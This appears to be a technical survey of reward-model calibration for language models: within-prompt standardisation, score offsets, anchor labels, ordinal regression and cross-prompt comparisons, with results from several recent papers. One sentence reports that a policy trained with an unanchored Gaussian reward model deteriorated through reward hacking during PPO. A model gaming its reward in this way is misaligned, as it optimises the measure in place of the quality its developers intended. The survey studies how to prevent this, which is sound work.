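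*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses without scoring them. A language model judge compares every pair of responses on one criterion, such as an aspect of good fiction, and each response's reward is its win rate, the share of the other responses that it beats. The total reward is a weighted sum over the criteria, with half of the weight on the newest. Win rates always lie between 0 and 1, so every criterion has the same zero and unit. If the judge ranks the responses consistently, every criterion also has the same spread. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three win rates are one half and the criterion has no effect. But the judge has to name a winner even when two responses are almost equal, so if it consistently prefers some responses for trivial reasons, those preferences count in full.

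Another version compares each response with samples from the initial policy π₀, which serve the same purpose as the bank of reference responses described earlier. The response's reward is its percentile, the share of π₀'s responses to the prompt that score no higher. InfAlign and quantile reward policy optimisation, two methods for training language models, use percentiles of this kind. A percentile of 0.5 corresponds to π₀'s median response under every reward model, so the minimum or median across reward models no longer depends on their offsets.

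Percentiles also simplify the mathematics of training. If no two responses tie, the percentiles of π₀'s own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The normaliser from the formula for the optimal policy is then

Z(x) = ∫₀¹ exp(u/λ) du = λ(exp(1/λ) − 1),

which is the same for every prompt, about 1.72 when λ = 1. With a single reward model, the optimal policy therefore moves equally far from π₀ on every prompt, as measured by KL divergence. It moves as far on a prompt where all the responses are almost equally good as on one where they differ greatly.

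### When a tiny difference cancels a large one

This indifference to size is the main objection to standardising within prompts. Suppose a helpfulness model scores four responses at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a safety model scores them at 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw sum | Standardised helpfulness | Standardised safety | Standardised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
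| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −1.34 | 1.34 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would find the fourth response more helpful than the first 95% of the time, and the first safer than the fourth only 50.7% of the time. But the standardised helpfulness and safety scores cancel exactly, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If a second safety model gives the same scores as the first, the total is the negative of standardised helpfulness, and training favours the least helpful response.

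On an ordinary cooking question, every answer may be perfectly safe. The safety scores then differ only because of the safety model's errors. Standardising the scores enlarges these errors until they count as much as real differences in helpfulness.

The cancellation is sometimes correct. If the safety annotators were so careless that 0.01 points stood for a large difference in safety, the two goals really would be in balance, and the raw sum would give safety too little weight. The votes on this prompt aren't enough to tell whether that is the case. Scores on other prompts can help, because a gap of 0.03 is probably negligible if the safety model's scores usually differ by several points, but within-prompt standardisation discards that information.

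An example in Liu and colleagues' paper has the same problem. Three responses get 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so their totals are equal and GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. GDPO gives non-zero advantages for each reward separately, but these cancel when added with equal weights because the second reward is one minus the first. GDPO's total is therefore also zero, although the paper presents the example as a case in which GDPO gives non-zero advantages.

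### Dependence on the other candidates

Standardising a single model's scores never changes their order, but when the standardised scores of two models are added, the order of two responses can depend on a third. Suppose response A scores 2 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and response B scores 0 and 1. If the third response scores 10 and 0.5, A leads by 0.46 standard deviations in helpfulness and B leads by 2.45 in safety, so B ranks above A. If the third response scores 1 and 10 instead, A's lead is 2.45 and B's is only 0.22, so A ranks above B, even though the raw scores of A and B are the same in both cases.

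The policy that generates the candidates changes during training, so the effective weights change too. If 8 of 16 responses fail a pass-or-fail test, each failure scores −1. If the policy improves until only one fails, that failure scores −3.87. Standardising therefore penalises each failure more heavily as the policy gets closer to meeting the goal.

Standard deviations estimated from small groups are noisy. If scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate fluctuates by about 39% of the true value with 4 responses, 28% with 7, 18% with 16 and 15% with 24, which are the group sizes in the tool-use, answer-agreement, maths and image experiments respectively. Each reward's weight in the sum therefore fluctuates from prompt to prompt. Small groups also limit how high a response can score, because a standardised score cannot exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G, or 1.73 in a group of four.

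### Weights, gates and floors

The developer can multiply each standardised score by a weight. In the example, halving the weight on safety breaks the tie in favour of the fourth response, which is the correct choice. But suppose that on a second prompt the helpfulness scores are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the safety scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The standardised scores are identical to those on the first prompt, so any fixed weights that put the fourth response first there also put it first here, where it is the least safe and its gain in helpfulness is negligible.

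Adjusting the weights also gave only coarse control in Liu and colleagues' maths experiments. With the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many AIME responses exceeded the length limit under either GRPO or GDPO, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

Liu and colleagues got better results with a gate that gave the length reward only to responses that were also correct. Under GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Correctness is a convenient condition because a response is either correct or not. The paper's general formula gives one reward only when another reaches a threshold. If the reward being compared with the threshold comes from a Bradley-Terry model, the threshold again requires an absolute offset for every prompt.

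Gates can also depend on the prompt alone. In their second system, Ban and colleagues penalise unrequested additions to an image only if a language model has labelled the prompt as strict. The model's labels matched human labels on 89.5% of 400 prompts. A similar gate could switch off the safety reward on prompts where no likely answer is dangerous. In the example, this would fix the problem with the first prompt and keep the safety reward active on the second, but a wrong label could switch it off on a prompt that needs it.

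The developer can address the cause directly by setting a floor on the standard deviation and dividing by σₖ(x) or the floor, whichever is larger. With a floor of 0.5 on the safety model, the safety scores in the example become 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, and the sums run from −1.31 to 1.31 in the order of helpfulness. On the second prompt, with the same floor on the helpfulness model, the safety scores determine the ranking. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, but it is usually much too small to have this effect.

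The floor is in raw points, so it has to suit each model's unit. One reasonable choice is a fraction of the model's typical within-prompt standard deviation, measured on a calibration set. If the floor is higher than every prompt's standard deviation, all of a model's scores are divided by the same constant, as in the last row of the table of zeros and units.

Dropping the division altogether is riskier. In the tool-use experiment, Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and the model scored 0% on following the required format. But they had added the raw rewards, and the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. Dividing each reward by its own constant first would have reduced that imbalance.

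## Measuring the level with ratings, thresholds and cross-prompt comparisons

Standardising within a prompt gives the average candidate a score of zero, whether the candidates are excellent or worthless. On another view, the level is a fact about quality, and developers miss it only because they ask annotators the wrong question. In the earlier example of the two pairs of proofs, asking an annotator whether each proof is correct would distinguish the excellent pair from the worthless one. Developers can get this kind of data by having people rate single responses, judge whether a response meets a fixed standard, or compare responses to different prompts.

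### Ratings of single responses

Suppose annotators give each response a rating ℓ(x, y), say from 0 to 4. A developer can train a reward model to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error,

(r(x, y) − ℓ(x, y))².

Training a reward model to predict ratings with squared error is ordinary regression, and the loss depends on the offset, the constant C added to all the scores for a prompt. Let ē be the average of r − ℓ, the score minus the rating, over the responses to one prompt. Adding C changes the average loss by C² + 2Cē. The loss is lowest at C = −ē, which makes the average score equal the average rating. If two answers have ratings of 4 and 2, a model that scores them at −1 and −3 has a squared error of 25 on each, while a model that scores them at 4 and 2 has none. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both models.

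In the electrical analogy, a rating connects a response to earth, which sets the voltage of everything wired to that response. One well-measured rating for each group of responses linked by comparisons could therefore fix that group's offset, and the comparisons could determine the ranking, provided the developer knows how many reward points equal one rating point. On new prompts the network still has to predict the level from the text, but regression on ratings at least trains it to do so.

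*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Annotators saw two responses to a prompt, rated each for helpfulness and four other qualities, and said which they preferred and how strongly. All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The scores below are from RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that test whether a model scores the better of two responses higher.

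| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Learning the level did not make the models worse at ranking, since differences of a few tenths of a point are within sampling error. The table does not show whether the levels learned by regression are accurate, because RewardBench only compares responses to the same prompt.

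The method in the last row ranks responses best but may have lost the level. Its second stage uses a loss that ignores the offset, so training can shift the offsets set by regression. A developer who needs the level could keep a small regression term in the second stage.

Ratings are coarser than comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can add these fine differences to the level that ratings supply. Annotators could also mark a pair as having no valid response when both were too bad for a preference to be meaningful. This label is a judgement about level, but Bradley-Terry training cannot use it, and Wang and colleagues excluded such pairs from their preference data.

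### Ordinal regression on user satisfaction

Squared error assumes that the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale is as large as the step from 3 to 4, while ordinal regression needs only the order of the labels. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used ordinal regression to train reward models on users' reactions to the answers they received. They took conversations from WildChat, a large collection of exchanges between people and language models, and used the language model gpt-oss-120b to infer from each user's next message how satisfied they were.

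In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues then searched for less explicit signs of approval and dropped the neutral cases, which left them with about 186,000 answers labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

Their model predicts three probabilities for each answer, that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The training loss is the sum of the three ordinary yes-or-no losses. The reward is the expected label,

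R = 1 + P(ℓ > 1) + P(ℓ > 2) + P(ℓ > 3),

so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6.

A common way to produce such probabilities is P(ℓ > k) = σ(r − τₖ), with the same thresholds τₖ for every prompt. Adding a constant to r on one prompt then changes the probabilities and makes the fit worse. Adding the same constant to r on every prompt and to all the thresholds changes nothing, so the whole model has one free constant instead of one per prompt. The expected label depends only on the probabilities, so it has no free constant.

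Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, which the usual benchmarks do not measure. They collected 948 answers from conversations outside the training data, each labeled by whether the user received it well or badly. They calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen well-received answer scores higher than a randomly chosen badly received one. The two answers usually belong to different prompts, so arbitrary offsets between prompts lower the AUC. For example, if the two groups' scores follow normal distributions with means 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1, the AUC is 0.92. Adding a random offset to each prompt's scores, with a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, lowers it to 0.74, although every ranking within a prompt stays the same.

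WildReward had a significantly higher AUC than the reward models trained on preference pairs. This is the most direct evidence that absolute labels make scores more comparable across prompts, but the comparison favoured WildReward. It was trained and tested on data from the same collection, labelled by much the same automatic procedure, although two of the researchers checked the test labels by hand. The other models were trained on different data, so WildReward's higher AUC could be due to ordinal regression, familiar data or both. Training a Bradley-Terry model on pairs from the same conversations would help to separate the two effects.

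A reward model can also get a high AUC without judging answers well. Each test item has only one answer, so a model could do fairly well by learning which kinds of request tend to end in complaints. If people who ask for code complain more than people who ask for poems, a model trained on satisfaction will give code answers a lower level, even when they are as good as the poems.

### Two thresholds

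An anchor label records whether a single response meets a fixed standard, such as "at least acceptable". Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use such labels to fix the scale of a Gaussian reward model, which predicts how much people disagree about a response as well as how good they find it. Each response has a perceived quality U that follows a normal distribution with mean r(x, y) and standard deviation s(x, y). The chance that people prefer the first of two responses is

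P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Comparisons determine less here than in the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes a fixed amount of noise. Fang and colleagues show that adding a constant b to every r changes no probability, and neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number c. They treat b and c as constants for the whole model. But if every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, b and c can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. For the 5,323 MultiPref prompts, one Gaussian model therefore has at least 10,646 free constants rather than 2.

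Anchor labels for two standards fix them all. Let the standards correspond to thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ on the quality scale, the same for every prompt, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that a response passes each one. Under the model,

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂) / s).

Write z₁ and z₂ for the numbers with Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then r = τ₁ + s·z₁ and also r = τ₂ + s·z₂. Setting the two expressions equal gives

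s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, "acceptable" could be set at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If 84% of judgements put a response at or above acceptable and 50% put it at or above excellent, then z₁ ≈ 0.99 and z₂ = 0, so s ≈ 1 and r ≈ 1. The "acceptable" threshold alone would give only r ≈ 0.99s, which fits r = 1 with s = 1 as well as r = 5 with s = 5. One threshold is enough if the developer already knows the amount of noise.

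The numbers 0 and 1 are still a convention, but they mark the same standards for every prompt. Two reward models trained on judgements against those standards get the same zero and unit, even if their training data have no responses in common.

The estimates are poor for responses far from both thresholds. A response with r = 3 and s = 1 should pass the two standards 99.9% and 97.7% of the time. If 99 of 100 judges pass it on the first standard and 98 on the second, the formulas give r ≈ 8.5 and s ≈ 3.7. In practice, most responses would have only one judgement per standard, so the network has to estimate the probabilities from similar responses. Under smoothness assumptions, Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates of r and s converge to the true values, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets, comparisons or anchor labels.

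### What the anchor experiments measured

Fang and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true r and s. With anchor labels, the model recovered both, and it clearly outperformed a Gaussian model without anchors even when they corrupted 40% of the labels. But their formula makes the true rewards average zero across the responses to every prompt. Because the prompts don't differ in average level, the simulation can test whether anchors prevent false differences between them but not whether anchors recover real ones.

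They then trained reward models on four preference datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. These had no suitable absolute labels, so Fang and colleagues generated some automatically. One set came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model. Two more came from the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which graded each response on six qualities. In each case the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the labeller's scores. These are the RewardBench accuracies, in per cent, of models with 1 billion parameters:

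| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

The gains are large on MultiPref, where the Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing, and modest elsewhere. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the anchored models scored from 0.7 points below Bradley-Terry to 1.3 points above it.

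The anchored models also did better in both best-of-n selection and PPO. Fang and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref, using up to 64 responses for best-of-n selection, and scored the results with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b. During PPO, the Gaussian model without anchors soon deteriorated through reward hacking. In best-of-n selection, ranking by r minus a multiple of s worked better than ranking by r alone.

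None of these results shows that the level was right, because b(x) and c(x) do not affect the order of responses to the same prompt, even when a developer ranks the responses by r minus a multiple of s. The gains on RewardBench and in best-of-n selection must come from other information in the labels, such as which responses are better or more disputed. The Skywork model's labels were a good source of information about which responses are better, since its own RewardBench accuracy was 93.1%. A fairer control would train the Bradley-Terry model on Skywork's votes on the same pairs.

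Absolute labels did little to improve ranking in a related method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give a probability to each point on a rating scale. The preference loss depends on the chance that the better response gets the higher rating, so it does not fix the level, even on a bounded scale. Rating two responses 6 and 5 with certainty satisfies the loss as well as rating them 3 and 2. The paper therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which push the probability towards the matching part of the scale. Across four model sizes, the labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. This is roughly what one would expect if the labels mainly changed the level, which those benchmarks hardly test.

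### Comparisons across prompts

Comparisons can also determine relative levels if some of them connect responses to different prompts. If the responses to each of N prompts already form a connected group, N − 1 well-placed cross-prompt comparisons join the groups into one graph. Each reward model that learns from the data then has one free constant instead of one per prompt. For five models on the MultiPref prompts, 5,322 such links would reduce at least 26,615 free constants to 5, provided that each prompt's responses are connected. Connecting the graph with links between randomly chosen prompts would take roughly 23,000 of them.

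The arrangement of the links affects accuracy. Suppose annotators vote often enough on each link to estimate its quality gap with a standard error of 0.5. If the prompts form a chain, the errors accumulate, and the estimated difference in level between two prompts 100 links apart has a standard error of 5. If every prompt has a link to one central response, any two prompts are only two links apart and the standard error is 0.71. But the central response should not be much better or worse than the others. When the gap is 3 points, 95% of votes go the same way, and measuring the gap to the same precision takes about 5.5 times as many votes as when the responses are equally good.

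Sun and colleagues favor cross-prompt comparisons because they are easier to get right. Answers that one language model writes to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators make many mistakes when comparing them. They prove that if the qualities of answers to each prompt follow a normal distribution, the average quality gap between answers to randomly chosen prompts is at least as large as the gap between answers to the same prompt. For example, if the standard deviation of quality is 1 within prompts and 1 between prompts' averages, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula choose the better answer in about 73% of same-prompt pairs and 78% of cross-prompt pairs.

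*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports experiments on six language models' answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Each reward model learned from 40,000 comparisons, either between answers to the same prompt or between answers to randomly paired prompts. Sun and colleagues then used it to pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt. Cross-prompt training gave better selections for both datasets.

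Cross-prompt training had a larger advantage when the same-prompt answers were more alike. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked of ten answers, same-prompt training often produced a reward model of little use, and cross-prompt training helped greatly. When they paired the best answer with the worst, the advantage shrank. This fits their explanation that larger gaps between answers give cleaner labels, but best-of-n selection does not test whether the reward models learned the right level.

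Sun and colleagues used a published reward model to score the answers, then added random errors to its choices to imitate human annotators. The same kind of model judged the selected answers. No people took part in the comparisons, so the experiments don't show whether people can compare answers across prompts.

### Whether people can judge the level

People often decide whether an answer is good enough to send, but they seldom have to compare answers to different prompts, such as a recipe and a proof. An annotator asked to do this may judge each answer against a private standard, which amounts to giving two ratings. It is also ambiguous which answer counts as better. A partial solution to a hard problem may be more impressive than a perfect answer to an easy one, yet less useful to the person who asked. Annotators need to know whether the developer means impressiveness or usefulness by quality,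 and the right choice may depend on what the scores are for.

A developer can test whether cross-prompt votes fit a common scale by collecting them in loops. Suppose A₁ and A₂ answer one prompt, and B₁ and B₂ answer another. If annotators prefer A₁ to A₂ and B₁ to B₂ 73% of the time, each first answer is 1 point better than its partner. If they also choose A₂ and B₂ equally often, then A₁ and B₁ should be equally good. But if annotators prefer A₁ to B₁ 88% of the time, that implies a gap of 2 points instead of 0, so no set of scores can fit all the votes.

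Ratings and anchor labels avoid awkward comparisons between responses to unlike prompts, but they depend on raters keeping the same standard. A rater may become stricter with practice or more lenient when tired. If one person rates all the responses to a prompt, that person's strictness shifts every rating equally and can't be distinguished from an offset C(x). The ratings therefore measure the offset, but with error. If raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, averaging four independent raters per prompt reduces this error to 0.25 points. Shuffling the prompts keeps gradual drift from affecting one subject more than another, and asking raters to rate some earlier responses again would reveal the drift.

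The setting can also bias ratings. Wang and colleagues' annotators saw two responses together, so an average response may have received a lower rating beside an excellent one. Users' reactions have a different bias, because people complain about refusals even when refusing was correct. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels with this bias, or 0.3% of their dataset. Without the correction, their 4-billion-parameter model gave refusals lower scores in general. Its accuracy on RM-Bench prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless prompts where it should prefer a helpful answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

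### When another model supplies the labels

Replacing human judges with a reward model makes absolute labels cheap, but it can bring back the problem they were meant to solve. Suppose the labelling model's score is q(x, y) + D(x), where q is the response's true quality and D is the labeller's own offset. A response passes a threshold τ if

q(x, y) ≥ τ − D(x),

so the standard that it has to meet changes from prompt to prompt. A model that learns from these labels learns D(x) along with the quality, and more labels only make it copy D(x) more exactly.

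For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and two responses to a prompt have true qualities of −0.5 and 0.5. Both belong in the middle class. If the labeller's offset on that prompt is 2, it scores them at 1.5 and 2.5 and labels both good. If its offset is −2, it labels both bad.

This objection applies to Fang and colleagues' Skywork labels. Fang and colleagues subtract the labeller's average score over the training set before setting the thresholds, but this doesn't change the labels, because the thresholds are percentiles and shift with the scores. The objection also applies to Sun and colleagues' cross-prompt comparisons, since the labelling model's offsets help decide which of two answers to different prompts wins. Neither set of experiments could reveal the problem, because the tests compared responses to the same prompt.

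The case against using language models as graders is weaker. The DeepSeek models graded responses against written descriptions of quality, so the level of their scores is not arbitrary in the way that a Bradley-Terry model's is. They may still be more lenient about some subjects than others. The *WildReward* labels start from users' reactions, but when a reaction is unclear, the instructions to gpt-oss-120b let it judge the answer's quality itself.

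To see how serious the problem is, the developer could collect human labels on a modest sample and compare, for each subject, the share of responses that people pass with the share that the labeller passes. If the labeller passes far more medical answers than people do but the same share of coding answers, its standard varies with the prompt. Collecting enough human labels to replace the labeller may also cost less than it seems. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, using only half of the anchor labels hardly reduced RewardBench accuracy, although that test does not measure how well the level is preserved.

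Labels can help an ensemble even if their level is wrong. If five reward models learn from the same labeller, they all tend towards the same D(x), and their relative offsets shrink. Taking the minimum or median of their scores requires only that these relative offsets be small. But the models also learn the labeller's mistakes about individual responses, and combining their scores cannot correct those mistakes.

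## Does the offset a trained model happens to choose carry information?

Developers would not need absolute labels if trained reward models already scored answers at roughly the right level on each prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain that level, but a network uses the same weights to score every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt also affects the level of its scores on others. Developers who subtract the offset assume that this level is arbitrary, while those who filter a dataset by raw scores assume that it tracks quality.

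An experiment can distinguish between these assumptions because they imply opposite effects of centring. Suppose two answers to one prompt deserve ratings of 4 and 3, two answers to another deserve 2 and 1, and the developer keeps the two highest-scoring answers. If the raw scores equal the ratings, the developer keeps the answers rated 4 and 3, which average 3.5. Centring subtracts each prompt's mean score, which gives both prompts the same pair of scores, so the developer keeps the better answer to each and the average falls to 3. But if the first prompt's raw scores are 5 points too low, the developer keeps the answers rated 2 and 1 without centring, and centring raises the average from 1.5 to 3.

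### Predicting a prompt's average score

In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the average score of a language model's responses to a prompt from the prompt alone. This average includes the offset C(x), so in principle it might have been unpredictable.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues took 4,000 prompts, divided equally between chat, instruction following, maths and coding. Five language models from the Llama and Gemma families each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and three Bradley-Terry reward models scored them. Another network converted each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers. They then fitted a linear formula to half of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The table gives the share of variance that the formula explained (R²), with ranges over the five language models. A value of 0 means the formula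 did no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means it did worse.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Maths | Instruction following | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

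The level is not random, though it is much more predictable for some reward models and subjects than for others. Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so using one scale for all prompts may be the easiest way for a network to generalise. Alternatively, some kinds of response, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts some common structure.

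The level of a reward model's scores can be predictable without being correct. If a reward model took 3 points off every answer to a coding question, a linear formula would easily predict the deduction, but the deduction would not reflect the quality of the answers.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions for routing, or choosing a language model for each prompt. Their router picks the language model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a penalty for computing cost. With all three reward models, it gave a better trade-off between score and cost than sending every prompt to the same language model. With two of the three, it also beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best language model for that category.

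But routing does not test the offset C(x), because it compares language models on the same prompt under one reward model. The offset cancels even though each language model has its own prediction formula. The formulas come from ridge regression, whose predictions are linear in the scores used for fitting. If the formulas for two language models are fitted on the same prompts, the difference between their predictions is what ridge regression would predict from the differences in score, which do not contain C(x), so the router would make the same choices whatever the offsets were.

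### Selecting responses across prompts

Pooled selection does test the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol keeps a fixed share of the pool, usually 30%, and averages an outside measure of quality over the responses kept. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

The main pool came from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. It had 378 prompts with four responses each, and one annotator had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 454 responses at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and choosing them by their ratings would give 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were each used to choose responses by raw score, and the resulting averages were between 3.20 and 3.33.

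Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then centred the scores. They had two small language models each write six reference responses to every prompt, and subtracted the average score of these 12 from each of the four candidates' scores. Because this shifts all four scores by the same amount, it can change only how many responses each prompt contributes. They repeated the test on two other pools. One, from the RoSE dataset, contained summaries of 500 news articles, judged by the share of key facts they included. The other contained responses to 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. The table shows the effect of centring.

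| Reward model | Trained on | Helpfulness (0 to 4) | Facts included (0 to 1) | Instructions followed (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | −0.333 | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | −0.264 | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | −0.148 | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | −0.128 | +0.003 | −0.059 |
| URM | Ratings | −0.150 | −0.024 | −0.101 |
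| DPA | Ratings | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.107 |

Centring lowered quality in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception is ArmoRM on the summaries, where the 95% interval runs from −0.007 to +0.015 and so allows a small loss. This exception may be due to the choice of references, because the loss on the summaries was larger for every model when other summarising systems supplied them. For helpfulness and instruction following, all 95% intervals lie below zero.

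Centring also lowered the average helpfulness of the responses selected by the three models trained on comparisons rather than ratings, by 0.15 to 0.33 points. For the first Skywork model, it replaced half of the selected responses. The responses it removed had an average rating of 3.31 and those it added averaged 2.65, so the overall average fell by 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33. The model's share of the possible improvement over random selection fell from about half to about an eighth.

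The level mattered far more than the order on this pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the best result each model could have achieved by keeping its ranking within every prompt and changing only how many responses each prompt contributed. This would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. The order mattered less because it made no difference on 272 of the 541 prompts in the instruction-following pool, where either all six responses passed the strict check or all six failed.

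Noise in the references' scores seems to explain only part of the harm from centring. In a rough check that used the other rated responses to the same prompt as references, the loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one reference and 0.14 to 0.21 with three. If the loss falls in proportion to the noise, it would still be 0.10 to 0.17 points with an unlimited number of references.

Even perfect references would remove more than the offset. If a score is the response's true quality plus C(x), the references' average score is their own average quality plus C(x). Subtracting it leaves the response's advantage over the references, and discards any difference in quality between one prompt's references and another's. The loss therefore shows that the raw level was a better guide to quality than treating every prompt's references as equally good, but not that the raw level was accurate. But Modrzejewski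 and Radzikowski also used half of the prompts to select what fraction of the references' average to subtract, and the selected fraction was zero for five of the six models. For the sixth, it was a tenth using one half of the prompts and zero using the other.

WildReward, the model trained on users' reactions, also lost 0.17 points from centring. Two language models that rated responses directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

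Raw scores are still not safe to use with a fixed threshold. A threshold set to keep 30% of the responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The HelpSteer2 responses came from different language models, so some of the increase may reflect better answers, but a developer could not have known in advance how many would pass.

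It is also unclear how much a language model benefits from training on better-selected responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one policy on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores. Two language model judges found no difference between the policies, but the judges often changed their answers when the order of the responses was reversed, so the test could have missed a real difference.

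### Teaching the level, scrambling it or leaving it out

The models in the centring experiment differed in size, data and training method. To isolate the level, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models that differed only in how the loss treated each prompt's average. Let eⱼ be the score minus the human rating for response j, and ē the average of these errors over the n responses to a prompt. The squared-error loss splits into two parts:

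(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē².

The first part of the loss depends only on the gaps between responses to the same prompt, and the second depends only on the level. One set of models was trained on both parts. Another set was too, but its second part used the average rating of a randomly chosen other prompt. The last set was trained on the first part alone, which leaves the offset as free as the Bradley-Terry loss does.

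The models learned from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, with five random seeds for each combination of loss and size. These are the results on 1,123 new prompts, where random selection would give an average rating of 2.85:

| Parameters | Average ratings in training | Average rating of the best-scoring 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
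| | From other prompts | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| | Left out | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| | From other prompts | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| | Left out | 3.202 | 74.2% |

The models trained with correct averages selected better responses from the pool than the others with every seed at both sizes, but the models trained without any averages were the most accurate within prompts. A developer who chose between these models using a within-prompt benchmark such as RewardBench would therefore have picked the ones that selected worse responses.

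The models trained without averages still had informative levels, even though nothing in the loss pushed them towards the right ones. In a related experiment, 1.7-billion-parameter models learned from pairs of HelpSteer2 responses and then selected from the pool of 378 HelpSteer prompts. Centring, which removes the level, did at least as much harm to models trained without averages as to those trained on correct ones, lowering the average rating by 0.159 points compared with 0.141. The drop was only 0.067 points for models trained on other prompts' averages.

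Teaching the model the level still helped. On the same pairs, the average rating after selection was 3.04 with Bradley-Terry training and 3.22 with regression with correct averages. Their accuracies within prompts were 66.8% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Levels that people's ratings lack

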